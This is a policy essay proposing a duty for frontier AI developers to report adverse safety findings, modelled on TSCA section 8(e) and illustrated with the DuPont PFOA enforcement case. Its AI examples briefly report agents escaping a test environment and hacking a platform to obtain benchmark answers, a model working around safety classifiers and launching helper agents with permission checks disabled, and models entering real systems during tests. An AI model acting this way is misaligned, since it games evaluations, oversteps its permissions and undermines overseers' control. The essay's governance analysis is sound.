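# Designing a duty on frontier AI developers to report adverse safety findings

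## What an adverse-finding duty is, and how it differs from incident reporting

An adverse-finding duty legally requires a company to tell a public authority, without being asked, when it has information suggesting that its product is more dangerous or less well controlled than it has told the authorities or the public. The duty applies whether or not anyone has been harmed. American chemical companies have had such a duty since the 1970s, under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. No equivalent duty clearly applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and the European Union have passed reporting laws for these developers, but those laws mostly require them to report incidents, after something has gone wrong.

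Suppose a developer plans to release a model in March. In January it removes the model's safeguards (measures such as refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop dangerous abilities from causing harm) and asks five outside biologists to test how far the model could help someone plan a biological attack. The company has said publicly that its models offer little beyond a textbook, but three of the biologists report that using the new model was like having a specialist on call. The other two are unimpressed. Staff argue over whether five people are too few to draw a conclusion from, management orders more tests, and the model stays on the company's own servers. Nobody has been harmed, and no law clearly requires the company to tell anyone about the results.

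The panel's result is an adverse finding, and would be one even if the doubters on the staff turned out to be right, because the definition depends on what the information suggests and does not require proof. An incident report, by contrast, is one that a company must make because a defined event has happened, often one that caused harm. If a contractor used the unguarded model to make a pathogen and people fell ill, that would be an incident. If a colleague noticed and cut off the contractor's access in time, it would be a near miss, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, defines as an event that could have caused harm but did not. The January result is neither, because it gave people new information but involved no such event.

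Lawyers use the word "trigger" for the facts that oblige a company to report once it knows them. Present laws don't cover the January result because nearly all their triggers are events.

### Events and information

The industry draws the same distinction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes incident reporting as reactive, meaning that a company notifies an authority after a specific event meets defined criteria. The Forum generally places near misses and early-warning signals under voluntary sharing. Under this division, the January result would reach a government only if the developer chose to send it.

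The statutes differ in detail, but they mostly cover harm that has already happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" rests mainly on such harm and leaves out near misses. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a single definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, so a biologist's rating fits none of the four.

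California asks the largest developers for quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, so the result might eventually appear in one, described however the company chooses. But according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law does not require a company to report a specific and substantial danger to the public as such, though it protects certain employees who report one.

Widening the definition of an incident to include near misses would still leave out some adverse findings. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that did or could have caused harm, and other industries already do the same. International aviation rules require investigation of near misses on a no-blame principle, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes, and *AI threats to national security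 can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) finds that other security-critical sectors also count near misses and precursors as incidents. AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, and one would be worth having. But it would still cover only events, so it would leave out a bad test result from a laboratory where everything worked as planned.

Some cases are both incidents and adverse findings. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, to get the answers to the benchmark they were working on. The hack was an incident with a victim, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws clearly required a report, since someone would first have to settle whether the models had deceived OpenAI and whether catastrophic risk had materially risen. They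 would base reporting on what is most likely to update the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Under such a rule, the finding to report is that the test environment failed to contain the agents, which would have been worth reporting even if they had not hacked anyone.

An adverse-finding duty does not make incident reports redundant. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for event-based reporting because many risks depend on context and may appear only after release. An adverse-finding duty covers risks that a test has already revealed but only the developer knows about. A former US executive order partly did this by requiring companies to disclose the results of their red-team exercises (attempts by testers to draw out dangerous behaviour). But as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes, the order never required them to run particular evaluations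 or to report that a particular capability had emerged.

### How developers find out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause mass harm. Developers often run it on a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model describes the main methods. Experts work through attack scenarios with the model and score its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). Automated tasks produce a numerical score, and Anthropic treats scores above a stated threshold as notable. Uplift trials measure how much more often people with the model succeed at a harmful task than people without it, a difference called uplift.

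A bad result is rarely one clear number. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, where anything above 0.80 counts as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On a third test, of whether the model could get around the safety screening of DNA orders, it scored below even the "low concern" line, but Anthropic doubts that this test is a good proxy for real danger. The biology experts gave a median score of 2. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while another gave it 0. In the summary at the front of the card, Anthropic states that the model has the capabilities of its lower weapons threshold, meaning it can give real help to someone with basic technical training, but in the chapter behind that summary, Anthropic says only that the model may cross the threshold. A law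 that requires companies to report "when a model crosses a threshold" would have to account for that difference.

Reassuring results also become outdated. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial with novices and found that the models of the time had often given wrong advice. Models' advice has since become more accurate, so the 2025 trial is weak evidence about a model of late 2026.

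An alignment test checks whether a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend and would not approve. Testers give the model simulated work and count how often it does so, or they search records of real use. OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra model through a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and reported about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for another of its models, Sol. A bad result is often a section of a log that someone has to interpret. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers (the filters that screen its inputs and outputs) and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

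Sometimes a developer holds evidence of an incident in logs that nobody has read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during security tests, after being told that they were in a simulation. The company found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months, apparently without anyone noticing. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

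In a safeguard test, evaluators try to get past a model's protections, or switch off one layer to see whether the next one holds. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the independent evaluator SecureBio tested it with the outer filters off, leaving only the model's own training to prevent a dangerous answer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that an early variant refused 2.1% of one set of hazardous biology requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated variant refused every request even with the filters off, and versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI released the model on November 17. Nobody was harmed, OpenAI fixed the fault within about a week, and reasonable people could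 disagree about whether a regulator needed to know.

### What developers choose to publish

Much of what outsiders know about such results comes from documents the developers write themselves. A system card is published with a new model and describes how the model did in testing. A risk report covers all of a company's models and argues for an overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight numbered claims to make its case on misalignment alone.

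These documents contain plenty of bad news. OpenAI volunteered that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers the gap in detail. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and Anthropic's review found no clear misuse. Its previous report, in February, had not considered the contractor platforms and had called the risk very low. Anthropic now says the risk in February was low rather than very low. This is an adverse finding in the strict sense, because it contradicted what the company had told the public. The gap ended in April, and the public learned of it in mid-August because Anthropic decided to publish.

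An author can also mislead without writing a false sentence, by choosing which evidence to include. If the developer in the January panel example had also run six automated tests with unremarkable scores, its system card could truthfully report those scores, say they are in line with earlier models, and leave out the panel of biologists. A reader would be unlikely to notice the omission because system cards vary so much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these evaluations, found little consistency in the details that developers provide. California forbids the largest developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a court might well find such a card misleading, but somebody would first have to find out about the panel.

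How much outside reviewers can help depends on what the developer allows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to publish this notice. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

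An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had less to go on. It was based only on the company's internal version of the report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions. Anthropic also had one of its Claude models check a draft against internal records. The Next Web reports that the model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized the complete removal of an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticism but still left the incident out. It may have had good reasons for each of these redactions, but it alone judged whether they were justified.

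Promises to inform governments leave developers just as much discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment that, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company will "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities. The company decides which information is relevant.

### The argument over a duty, and four questions for its design

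The case for an adverse-finding duty is that developers learn of dangers first, sometimes months before anyone outside, and governments cannot prepare for dangers they do not know about. The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad triggers would produce so many reports that the serious ones would be hard to pick out. A report detailed enough to be useful may also contain hazardous information, and each copy increases the risk of a leak. A company that must report whatever its risk assessments find also has a reason to skip them or do them badly, as Arnold and Llerena warn, unless the law sets a minimum standard of testing.

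Wei and Heim break the design of an incident reporting system into seven dimensions. For an adverse-finding duty, most of the difficulty lies in four questions.

1. What triggers a report? In the January case, someone has to say whether three impressed biologists out of five are enough. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, writing about a government-run programme, argues that the threshold for reporting a capability should sit below the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The same reasoning holds for a private developer, since a report that waits for intolerable danger leaves no time to act on it.
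2. Who owes the report, and when? The biologists knew before the managers did. SecureBio had its preliminary findings four days after it got access to the model, and it does not work for OpenAI. The clock could start with the first worrying score or only after a second round of tests has confirmed it, and a company that dislikes the answer can always order a third.
3. Who receives it? The receiving authority needs people who can read a virology result, the means to keep it secret, and some power to act on it or a route to a body that has such power.
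4. How does anyone check that the company has complied? *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to blunt an evaluation: put little effort into drawing out the dangerous ability, hand outside testers a weaker version of the model, skip the relevant test, or leave out the key result. A bare duty to report reaches only the last of these.

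## How TSCA section 8(e) works, clause by clause

Section 8(e) is a single sentence in the U.S. Congress' *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976). It applies to any person who "manufactures, processes, or distributes in commerce" a chemical. If that person "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical "presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment", they must "immediately inform" the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The only exception is for a person with "actual knowledge" that the agency has been "adequately informed". The duty took effect on January 1, 1977, without the EPA having to issue regulations first.

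Congress left most of these phrases undefined, so the EPA published an interpretation in 1978. The current version is the EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), which calls what a company must report "substantial-risk information". Companies are supposed to read it alongside the 1978 statement, a 1991 guide and a 2005 correction, all of which still appear in the EPA's *Guidance Documents on Substantial Risk Notifications under TSCA*.

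### Why Congress wanted the duty

Before 1976 a chemical company could learn that its product was dangerous and keep the finding to itself. In a passage quoted by the EPA, the Senate Commerce Committee's report on the bill that became TSCA criticized companies for withholding information that would have revealed hazards "at a much earlier date". The scandal at the time was over Kepone, an insecticide whose manufacture had poisoned dozens of workers in Virginia and led the governor to close the James River to fishing. In *Reporting Substantial Risks Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act*, a lawyer's guide written as the first reports were coming in, Kahan (1978) names Kepone as the kind of risk Congress meant section 8(e) to prevent.

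Kahan traces the wording of section 8(e) to a 1966 law on vehicle safety and to the Consumer Product Safety Act, which contains almost the same words about information that "reasonably supports the conclusion". Those laws mainly cover defects, meaning products that came out wrong. A chemical can be exactly what its maker intended and still cause cancer, so section 8(e) covers risk instead. A reporting duty for AI models needs the same change, because a model that gives expert help with a pathogen may be working as designed.

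### Who is covered, and when they "obtain" information

The duty covers manufacturers, importers, processors and distributors. There is no exemption for small firms, small volumes, chemicals made only for export, or research and development, according to the EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*. Pesticides sold as pesticides (Kepone included) fall under other laws, as do food, drugs, cosmetics, tobacco and nuclear material. But section 8(e) does apply to a new pesticide during research, until the company applies for an experimental permit or a registration.

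Knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to report it. An independent laboratory that finds tumours in a client's rats need not tell the EPA, because it doesn't make or sell the chemical. The client must report instead. Under the EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991), a company also need not report on a chemical that it used to make but has discontinued. Anyone may send the EPA a voluntary "For Your Information" notice, but a company can't use one in place of a required report. The EPA has issued notices of non-compliance to firms that submitted reportable findings on time but labelled them as voluntary notices.

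A company obtains information when it "first comes into possession of or knows of" it, and the company is generally taken to know what its qualified employees know. The EPA also counts whatever a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to know. A 1977 draft would have included information that a company did not have but could get by asking. Importers in particular objected, since they often had little access to their suppliers' files, and the agency dropped the idea. The EPA's question-and-answer page, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, restates the current position that nobody has to search for information or make extraordinary efforts to acquire it, but that negligence and deliberate avoidance are no excuse for not having it.

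### How much evidence is enough

The 1977 draft would also have started the duty as soon as information "may suggest" a substantial risk. Companies objected that the statute requires reasonable support, and that a proper risk assessment can take from months to several years. The agency dropped the phrase but answered that reasonable support for a conclusion is different from the conclusion itself and usually comes earlier. A company must report once it has that support, without waiting to reach the conclusion.

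The 2003 guidance keeps this position. A person "should not delay reporting until he obtains conclusive information". The evidence should "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical", but it need not settle whether the risk is substantial. The 1991 guide seems to set a slightly lower standard, a "plausible link" between a serious effect and one or a few chemicals.

Preliminary results can be reportable. The EPA asks for them from incomplete studies "where appropriate", which Kahan thought gave companies no real help in deciding what to report. The agency's later answers are more specific. In long cancer studies, researchers kill some of the animals partway through to examine them. If these animals show a statistically or biologically significant increase in tumours, the company should report it, even if all the tumours are benign. Draft reports and results passed on by telephone can also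 be reportable. Tests on cells in a dish carry less weight than tests on live animals, so the company may first consider whether other evidence supports them. Computer modelling alone is not enough to require a report.

A single human case can be enough to require a report if it strongly implicates one or a few chemicals, but most single cases don't. In November 1977 the Velsicol Chemical Corporation reported one employee's allergic reaction to a substance at work. The agency took no action because the reaction was minor and the employee had handled many other chemicals. Kahan cites the notice as a sign that some companies were being cautious, "and possibly overcautious".

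By 1991 the EPA was more worried about companies failing to report. In recent enforcement cases, it had found companies "wrongly discounting" serious findings through a "weight-of-the-evidence" assessment, in which they weighed the bad result against everything else they knew about the chemical and decided there was nothing to report. The EPA held that companies should consider certain serious effects for immediate reporting without further evaluation. Kahan had already advised companies to file promptly and continue testing, though he thought they could get a second opinion first if the original one rested on questionable data.

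In the January example, management responded to the biologists' ratings by ordering more tests. Under the chemical standard, the company could still argue that five people's impressions are too unreliable to support any conclusion, but not that it was waiting for proof or that six unremarkable automated scores outweighed the panel's ratings.

### Which risks are "substantial"

To decide whether a risk is substantial, the EPA asks how serious the effect is and whether it has already happened or how likely it is to happen. The more serious the effect, the less the probability matters. For cancer, birth defects, mutations, death, and serious or prolonged incapacitation, the agency gives exposure relatively little weight and treats the chemical's presence in commerce as sufficient evidence of exposure. Environmental effects must meet further conditions. When a chemical builds up in fish to over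 5,000 times its concentration in the water within 30 days, for example, the company has to report it only if widespread exposure is possible and there is also some "non-trivial" harm.

For acute poisoning, the agency has quantified the trade-off using the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals in a test.

| LD50 by mouth (mg per kg of body weight) | EPA, 1991 guide | EPA, current answers |
|---|---|---|
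| Up to 5 | Report regardless of exposure | Report regardless of exposure |
| 5 to 50 | Report if exposure is actual or reasonably expected | Report regardless of exposure |
| 50 to 500 | Depends on exposure and other information | Depends on exposure |
| Above 500 | No separate cut-off | No report needed |

The current version is stricter in the second row and more lenient in the last. It also sets a clearer threshold for reporting contamination. Kahan complained in 1978 that scientists disagree about what is non-trivial or ecologically significant, and when the agency consulted on changes in 1993, companies and trade associations asked for "bright lines" and a decision tree. The agency agreed to let companies use existing benchmarks for contamination, such as the legal limits for drinking water, and they need not report a contaminant found at or below those levels.

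Few people are exposed to chemicals still in the laboratory, so in its 1991 guide the agency did not usually expect a report on a research chemical in the 5 to 50 range. But if tests on a research chemical show cancer, birth defects or nerve damage, the company should not discount the results because it believes nobody is exposed. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not dismiss evidence of a catastrophic capability because it had not released the model.

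When the EPA decides whether a risk is substantial, it does not consider the economic and social benefits of using the chemical or the cost of restricting it. Under the 1976 Act, the agency weighed these later, because Congress told it to consider the economic and social impact of any action it took. The Act also used a separate term, "unreasonable risk", for the danger that would justify restricting a chemical. Kahan warned companies that the two tests overlap, so a report could give the agency much of its case for a restriction.

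### What a company need not report

Read strictly, the exception for what the agency already knows would help only a company that could prove it had "actual knowledge" that the EPA had been informed. The EPA has turned the exception into a list of sources. Companies need not report what they learn from scientific journals and databases, US news outlets, or published federal agency reports. A talk at a scientific conference is exempt only if an accurate record of it appears in a publication or database within 90 days. The EPA reasons that someone who reads a news article about another company's research can't judge the result without the underlying study, so the duty to report belongs to the company that produced the study.

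Findings that only corroborate a well-established effect are also exempt, but the agency defines corroboration narrowly. The new result must match earlier ones in respects such as dose, species, route of exposure, time to onset and severity. Under the 1991 guide, a finding does not count as corroboration if it shows a known effect at a lower dose or confirms an effect that was previously only suspected.

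The remaining exemptions prevent double reporting. A company does not have to file under section 8(e) if another law administered by the EPA requires it to report the same information, generally within 30 days, or within 90 days for contamination that is not an emergency. Industry wanted the exemption to cover every federal, state and local reporting rule. The EPA agreed to count reports to other federal agencies about contaminated sites, but not reports to state governments in general, because it could not be sure of receiving important information in time. Reporting a contaminated product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission does not exempt a company either, because the commission deals only with consumer products and could not address risks to factory workers or the environment.

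### "Immediately" means thirty days

In 1977 the EPA proposed to read "immediately" as 15 calendar days. Companies said internal procedures, the post and public holidays would use up most of that, and the 1978 statement allowed 15 working days. The 2003 guidance replaced this with 30 calendar days, counted from the day after the company obtains the information to the day the EPA receives the report. The EPA accepted that the statute would have justified a shorter period. It chose 30 days because companies had asked for more time and federal paperwork rules normally require at least that long. It judged that the delay would not stop it from learning of important risks in time.

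If a spill seriously threatens people's lives or health, the company should report the emergency by telephone as soon as it knows about it. The ordinary notice is a modest document that identifies the chemical, summarises the effect and gives the source of the information. The agency estimated that a first notice takes an average of 27 hours of work, including reviewing the data. If significant new information arrives afterwards, the company has a separate 30 days to report it.

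### The test applied to a group of dizzy workers

One EPA example, dizziness in exposed workers "together with preliminary experimental results demonstrating neurological dysfunctions", shows how weak pieces of evidence can add up. The details below are invented to show each step.

Suppose a company sells an industrial solvent. In March, several workers on one production line complain of dizziness. Dizziness is not among the most serious effects and has many causes, so the company can reasonably wait to report it. In May, halfway through a study the company is funding, a few rats become unsteady. This evidence is also weak, since the EPA's 1991 guide gave less weight to unsteadiness in only a few isolated animals.

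Together, the two findings meet the test. The duty applies because the company makes the solvent for sale. The effect is potentially grave, because dizziness and unsteadiness may both be early signs of lasting nerve damage, which would count as serious incapacitation. The workers are exposed to the solvent every day. They have the solvent in common, and the rat result involves the same organ system. The agency doesn't require proof, and this evidence falls well short of it. It makes no difference that the solvent is profitable or hard to replace. No exemption applies unless the scientific literature already documents the same effect at similar doses. The 30 days start in May, when the rat result reaches someone at the company who can see what it means, and they will probably run out before the study is finished.

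Stronger laboratory results would be reportable even without the evidence from the workers. In a case the EPA worked through in 1991, researchers gave rats single doses of between 50 and 2,000 mg per kg. All the rats on the highest dose died. Those on 1,000 mg survived but had convulsions, and those on 200 and 500 mg were unsteady and lethargic. The agency concluded that the company should report the results, because these effects appeared in rats that were not dying and so could not be explained as symptoms of dying.

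### What to notice before copying it

Section 8(e) doesn't mention research. It applies to manufacture "for commercial purposes", which the EPA interprets to include product research and development. Congress made special provision elsewhere in section 8 for small quantities of chemicals used only for research, and made none in section 8(e), but the coverage of research still depends on that interpretation. A law for frontier developers would do better to name research and internal use explicitly, because a developer may use a model inside the company for months before selling access to it, or may never sell access.

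Section 8(e) also creates no duty to test. If the solvent company had never paid for the rat study, it would have known only that some workers were dizzy, and it probably would have had nothing to report. Congress addressed testing in section 4 of the Act, which requires the agency to order tests when too little is known about a chemical's effects and the chemical either may present an unreasonable risk or is made in substantial quantities with substantial exposure. Arnold and Llerena worry that a reporting duty gives AI developers a reason to test less. The same worry applies to chemicals, and a legislature that copied section 8(e) alone would leave out the section that provides for testing.

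Nearly all the detail in this section comes from non-binding EPA guidance. The statutory duty is binding, and the EPA considers the guidance when enforcing it, but the thresholds, the exemptions and the 30-day deadline are the agency's interpretation, which it may change without notice or consultation. This has let the agency adjust the rules without going back to Congress, but it has also left companies unsure what they had to report. In 1991, firms deciding whether to join a voluntary audit programme asked what the provisions on environmental contamination meant. The agency suspended those provisions that June and told companies to rely on the wording of the statute until it published a replacement, which it did in June 2003.

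A twelve-year delay would be much worse for AI, where a test can become outdated within a year. The 1976 Act contains a possible remedy in section 4, which required the agency to review the adequacy of its testing standards at least once every twelve months. The Act did not require such reviews for the section 8(e) guidance.

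## What the DuPont case shows about enforcing the duty

The long gap in the EPA's guidance weakened part of its case against the chemical company DuPont. The case concerned PFOA, a synthetic chemical that DuPont had used since 1951 to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The EPA accused the company of withholding evidence that PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their babies and had got into the neighbours' drinking water. DuPont settled in December 2005 for the largest penalty the agency had ever obtained under section 8(e).

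Nakayama, the EPA's head of enforcement, set out the settlement terms for the agency's appeals board in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (2005). He was unusually frank about what the EPA might have lost at trial. The case never reached a full hearing, so no judge tested the EPA's account of the facts, though most of it draws on DuPont's own documents.

### What DuPont knew

In March 1981 3M, which made PFOA and sold it to DuPont, warned that some rat pups in an experiment seemed to have damaged eyes. Later studies did not reproduce the damage. That spring DuPont compiled blood results for eight pregnant employees. One had 0.078 parts per million of PFOA in her blood, and her baby's umbilical cord blood had 0.055. The page of results lists the child as normal. In December a mother whose child had 0.4 parts per million asked whether a baby's liver was easier to damage than an adult's,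 and the plant passed her question on to the company's head office. The following March, DuPont told the EPA that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats but did not mention the employees.

From 1984 DuPont also sampled drinking water near the plant and found PFOA in the public supplies of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio. In 1987 the tap water at a general store and another local business contained 1.9 parts per billion (ppb). In 1988 the employee writing up the results listed 2.2 ppb for his own house.

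On June 6, 1991, DuPont set a drinking water guideline of 1 ppb, a level it expected people to tolerate around the clock without any effect. (DuPont says the figure was provisional until February 1992.) The company had already bought the old Lubeck wells, and the town was using new ones 2.7 miles from the plant. On June 23, a new well tested at 2.4 ppb. According to the EPA, DuPont began reviewing its water results three days later to decide whether it had to report them under section 8(e), and concluded that it did not. In August, a home tap reached 3.9 ppb.

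In January 2000 a DuPont lawyer told General Electric that the company's reasons for not reporting included that 3M had already sent the EPA its toxicology studies and that DuPont had told the agency's waste programme in 1990 that the Lubeck wells contained PFOA. The EPA objected that the 1990 document gave the impression of a past leak, confined to a small area that DuPont was buying up. DuPont had not told the agency about PFOA levels in people's homes. An AI developer could similarly argue that it had reported a finding because a sentence deep in a system card mentioned it, so a law should specify which office a company must tell and how clearly it must describe the finding.

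### How the EPA found out

Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contamination around the plant, got the documents through the litigation. DuPont handed over the blood results in September 2000 and the water results in October, but still sent neither to the EPA. Bilott mailed copies to the agency in March 2001.

The EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. Within about a month, DuPont had new blood results for twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels averaged 67 ppb, compared with roughly 5 ppb in the general population. DuPont gave these results to Bilott by August 5 but did not report them to the EPA within the required 30 days, even though the agency was already prosecuting it for withholding data on the same chemical. Bilott sent the results to the EPA in September, and the agency filed a second complaint in December. During settlement talks, DuPont delivered 41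 boxes of documents. The EPA already had most of the contents, but found three animal studies that it should have had since 1997.

The settlement covered eight counts, all but the third under section 8(e):

- Count 1: the 1981 blood results.
- Count 2: the PFOA in tap water.
- Count 3: a breach of DuPont's hazardous-waste permit. In 1997 the EPA had used the permit to ask for "known toxicological information" on PFOA, and DuPont's reply left out the 1981 blood results.
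- Count 4: the blood results for the twelve residents.
- Count 5: blood results for ten other residents.
- Counts 6 to 8: the three 1997 studies, in which rats inhaled other chemicals of the same family.

The EPA learned all of this from outsiders rather than from inspectors. Bilott supplied the key evidence for the first four counts, and DuPont supplied the rest after the EPA sued. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, claimed in a release carried by CSRwire, *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005), that the EPA had learned of the cover-up from the group's petition.

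The residents could sue because they had been drinking the water, and their lawsuit gave them access to DuPont's files. A bad evaluation result usually has no victims. In the January example, nobody has been harmed, so nobody has grounds to sue and demand the biologists' ratings. The EPA learned of the most important violation of section 8(e) through the residents' lawsuit, so a legislature that copied the section for AI would have to provide another way to discover violations.

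### DuPont's defence

DuPont maintained that the 1981 results only confirmed what it had reported about rats and did not establish a substantial risk. One of its experts said that any reasonably knowledgeable toxicologist would have expected PFOA to cross the human placenta. An expert for the EPA said that PFOA's easy passage was surprising because it is a large, electrically charged molecule, and that the rate of transfer mattered a great deal. DuPont's expert answered that one sample taken at one moment could not be used to determine a rate.

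The EPA had the stronger argument. Under the agency's narrow definition of corroboration, a human result does more than confirm a rat study, and the agency had no other human data on the question. But DuPont's point about the single sample was reasonable.

On Count 3, DuPont noted that the EPA had not asked for "all" toxicological information. Administrative Law Judge Barbara Gunning left the facts of that count for a hearing, but she called it "untenable" for a company to decide alone what is relevant and withhold the rest without telling the agency.

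DuPont also argued that the tap water was safe. It cited a panel that included EPA scientists and had found that a lifetime of drinking water with up to 150 ppb of PFOA was not expected to cause harm. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* shows that the agency used 150 ppb in a 2002 order about water near the plant, lowered the level to 0.5 ppb in 2006 and 0.4 ppb in 2009, and adopted 0.07 ppb in 2017. DuPont's highest home-tap result, 3.9 ppb, was about a fortieth of the 2002 level but more than fifty times the 2017 level. If a company only has to report what experts already agree is dangerous, it can in good faith keep quiet until the experts change their minds, which may happen slowly without the company's data.

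DuPont said the settlement closed the matter "without any admission of liability", according to HealthDay's *EPA Fines DuPont $16.5M for Teflon Cover-Up*. A spokesperson quoted in *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005) said the company had simply interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA.

### From $184 million to $10 million

The Toxic Substances Control Act sets a maximum penalty for each day of a violation. Nakayama first calculated the maximum penalty for Count 1 if the EPA won every point. He counted from June 15, 1981, when DuPont had the blood results, to March 6, 2001, when the EPA received them from Bilott. For the first 5,709 days the maximum was $25,000 a day, or $142,725,000. An inflation adjustment then raised the maximum to $27,500 a day, which adds $41,112,500 for the remaining 1,495 days and brings the total to $183,837,500.

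DuPont could challenge that figure on two grounds. It was ready to argue that the blood results were not that significant. This mattered because EPA policy reserves the full daily rate for omissions that directly disrupt the agency's ability to deal with a serious risk, and divides the rate by 30 for lesser omissions. DuPont could add that no judge had ever awarded the full daily maximum under section 8(e).

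The other argument was about the time limit. A general federal law gives the government five years to bring a claim for civil penalties. The EPA argued that DuPont had committed a new violation every day it kept silent, so every day counted toward the penalty. Decisions of the agency's own appeals board supported this. But a judge might have accepted that theory and still limited the penalty to the five years before the complaint. Or a judge might have held that DuPont broke the law only once, in 1981, in which case the deadline had passed in 1986.

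| How a judge might have ruled on Count 1 | Days counted | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every day counts, at the full rate | 7,204 | $183,837,500 |
| Every day counts, but the omission did not directly disrupt the EPA's work | 7,204 | $6,127,917 |
| Only the last five years count, at the full rate | 603 | $16,582,500 |
| Only the last five years count, with no direct disruption | 603 | $552,750 |
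| The claim expired in 1986 | 0 | $0 |

Nakayama did not calculate the fourth row, which applies both reductions at once. He believed the EPA would have won on both points, but he was unwilling to risk the case on that belief.

The third row covers only 603 days because the EPA took more than three years to sue after Bilott's letter, and DuPont's violation had already ended when the letter arrived. If the agency had sued in March 2001, a five-year limit would have let it claim about $49 million for the period since March 1996. The delay cost the EPA two-thirds of what it could have claimed under that ruling.

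Both time limits reward a company for withholding information longer. Under the milder one, the penalty stops growing after five years of silence, and under the stricter one, the company then owes nothing. A federal appeals court strengthened this incentive in 1994, in a case 3M brought over other filings under the same Act, when it ruled that the five years run from the violation, not its discovery. A law for AI developers could prevent the dispute by making each day without a report a separate violation and starting the limitation period when the authority learns of the finding. It should also say that retiring a model does not end the violation. Otherwise, a developer could limit its liability by routinely replacing its models every few months.

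The higher daily rate was thirty times the lower one, but to get it the EPA had to show how its work would have gone if it had known in 1981 what it learned in 2001. An AI regulator would find that at least as hard to prove. Basing the penalty on what the company knew and how serious the finding looked at the time would be simpler.

The two sides settled the first four counts for $10 million in penalties, plus $5 million that DuPont would spend on environmental projects. Under the EPA's penalty policy, the penalty for those counts would have been about $7.5 million if a judge had applied the lower rate to Count 1 and counted every day. The other four counts added $250,000 in penalties and $1.25 million in projects. The total was $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in projects, or about 9% of the theoretical maximum for Count 1 alone.

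The EPA (2005) said the penalty was the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case under any environmental statute. It was still much smaller than the $107.6 million DuPont had agreed to that February to settle a class action by residents, according to WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical*.

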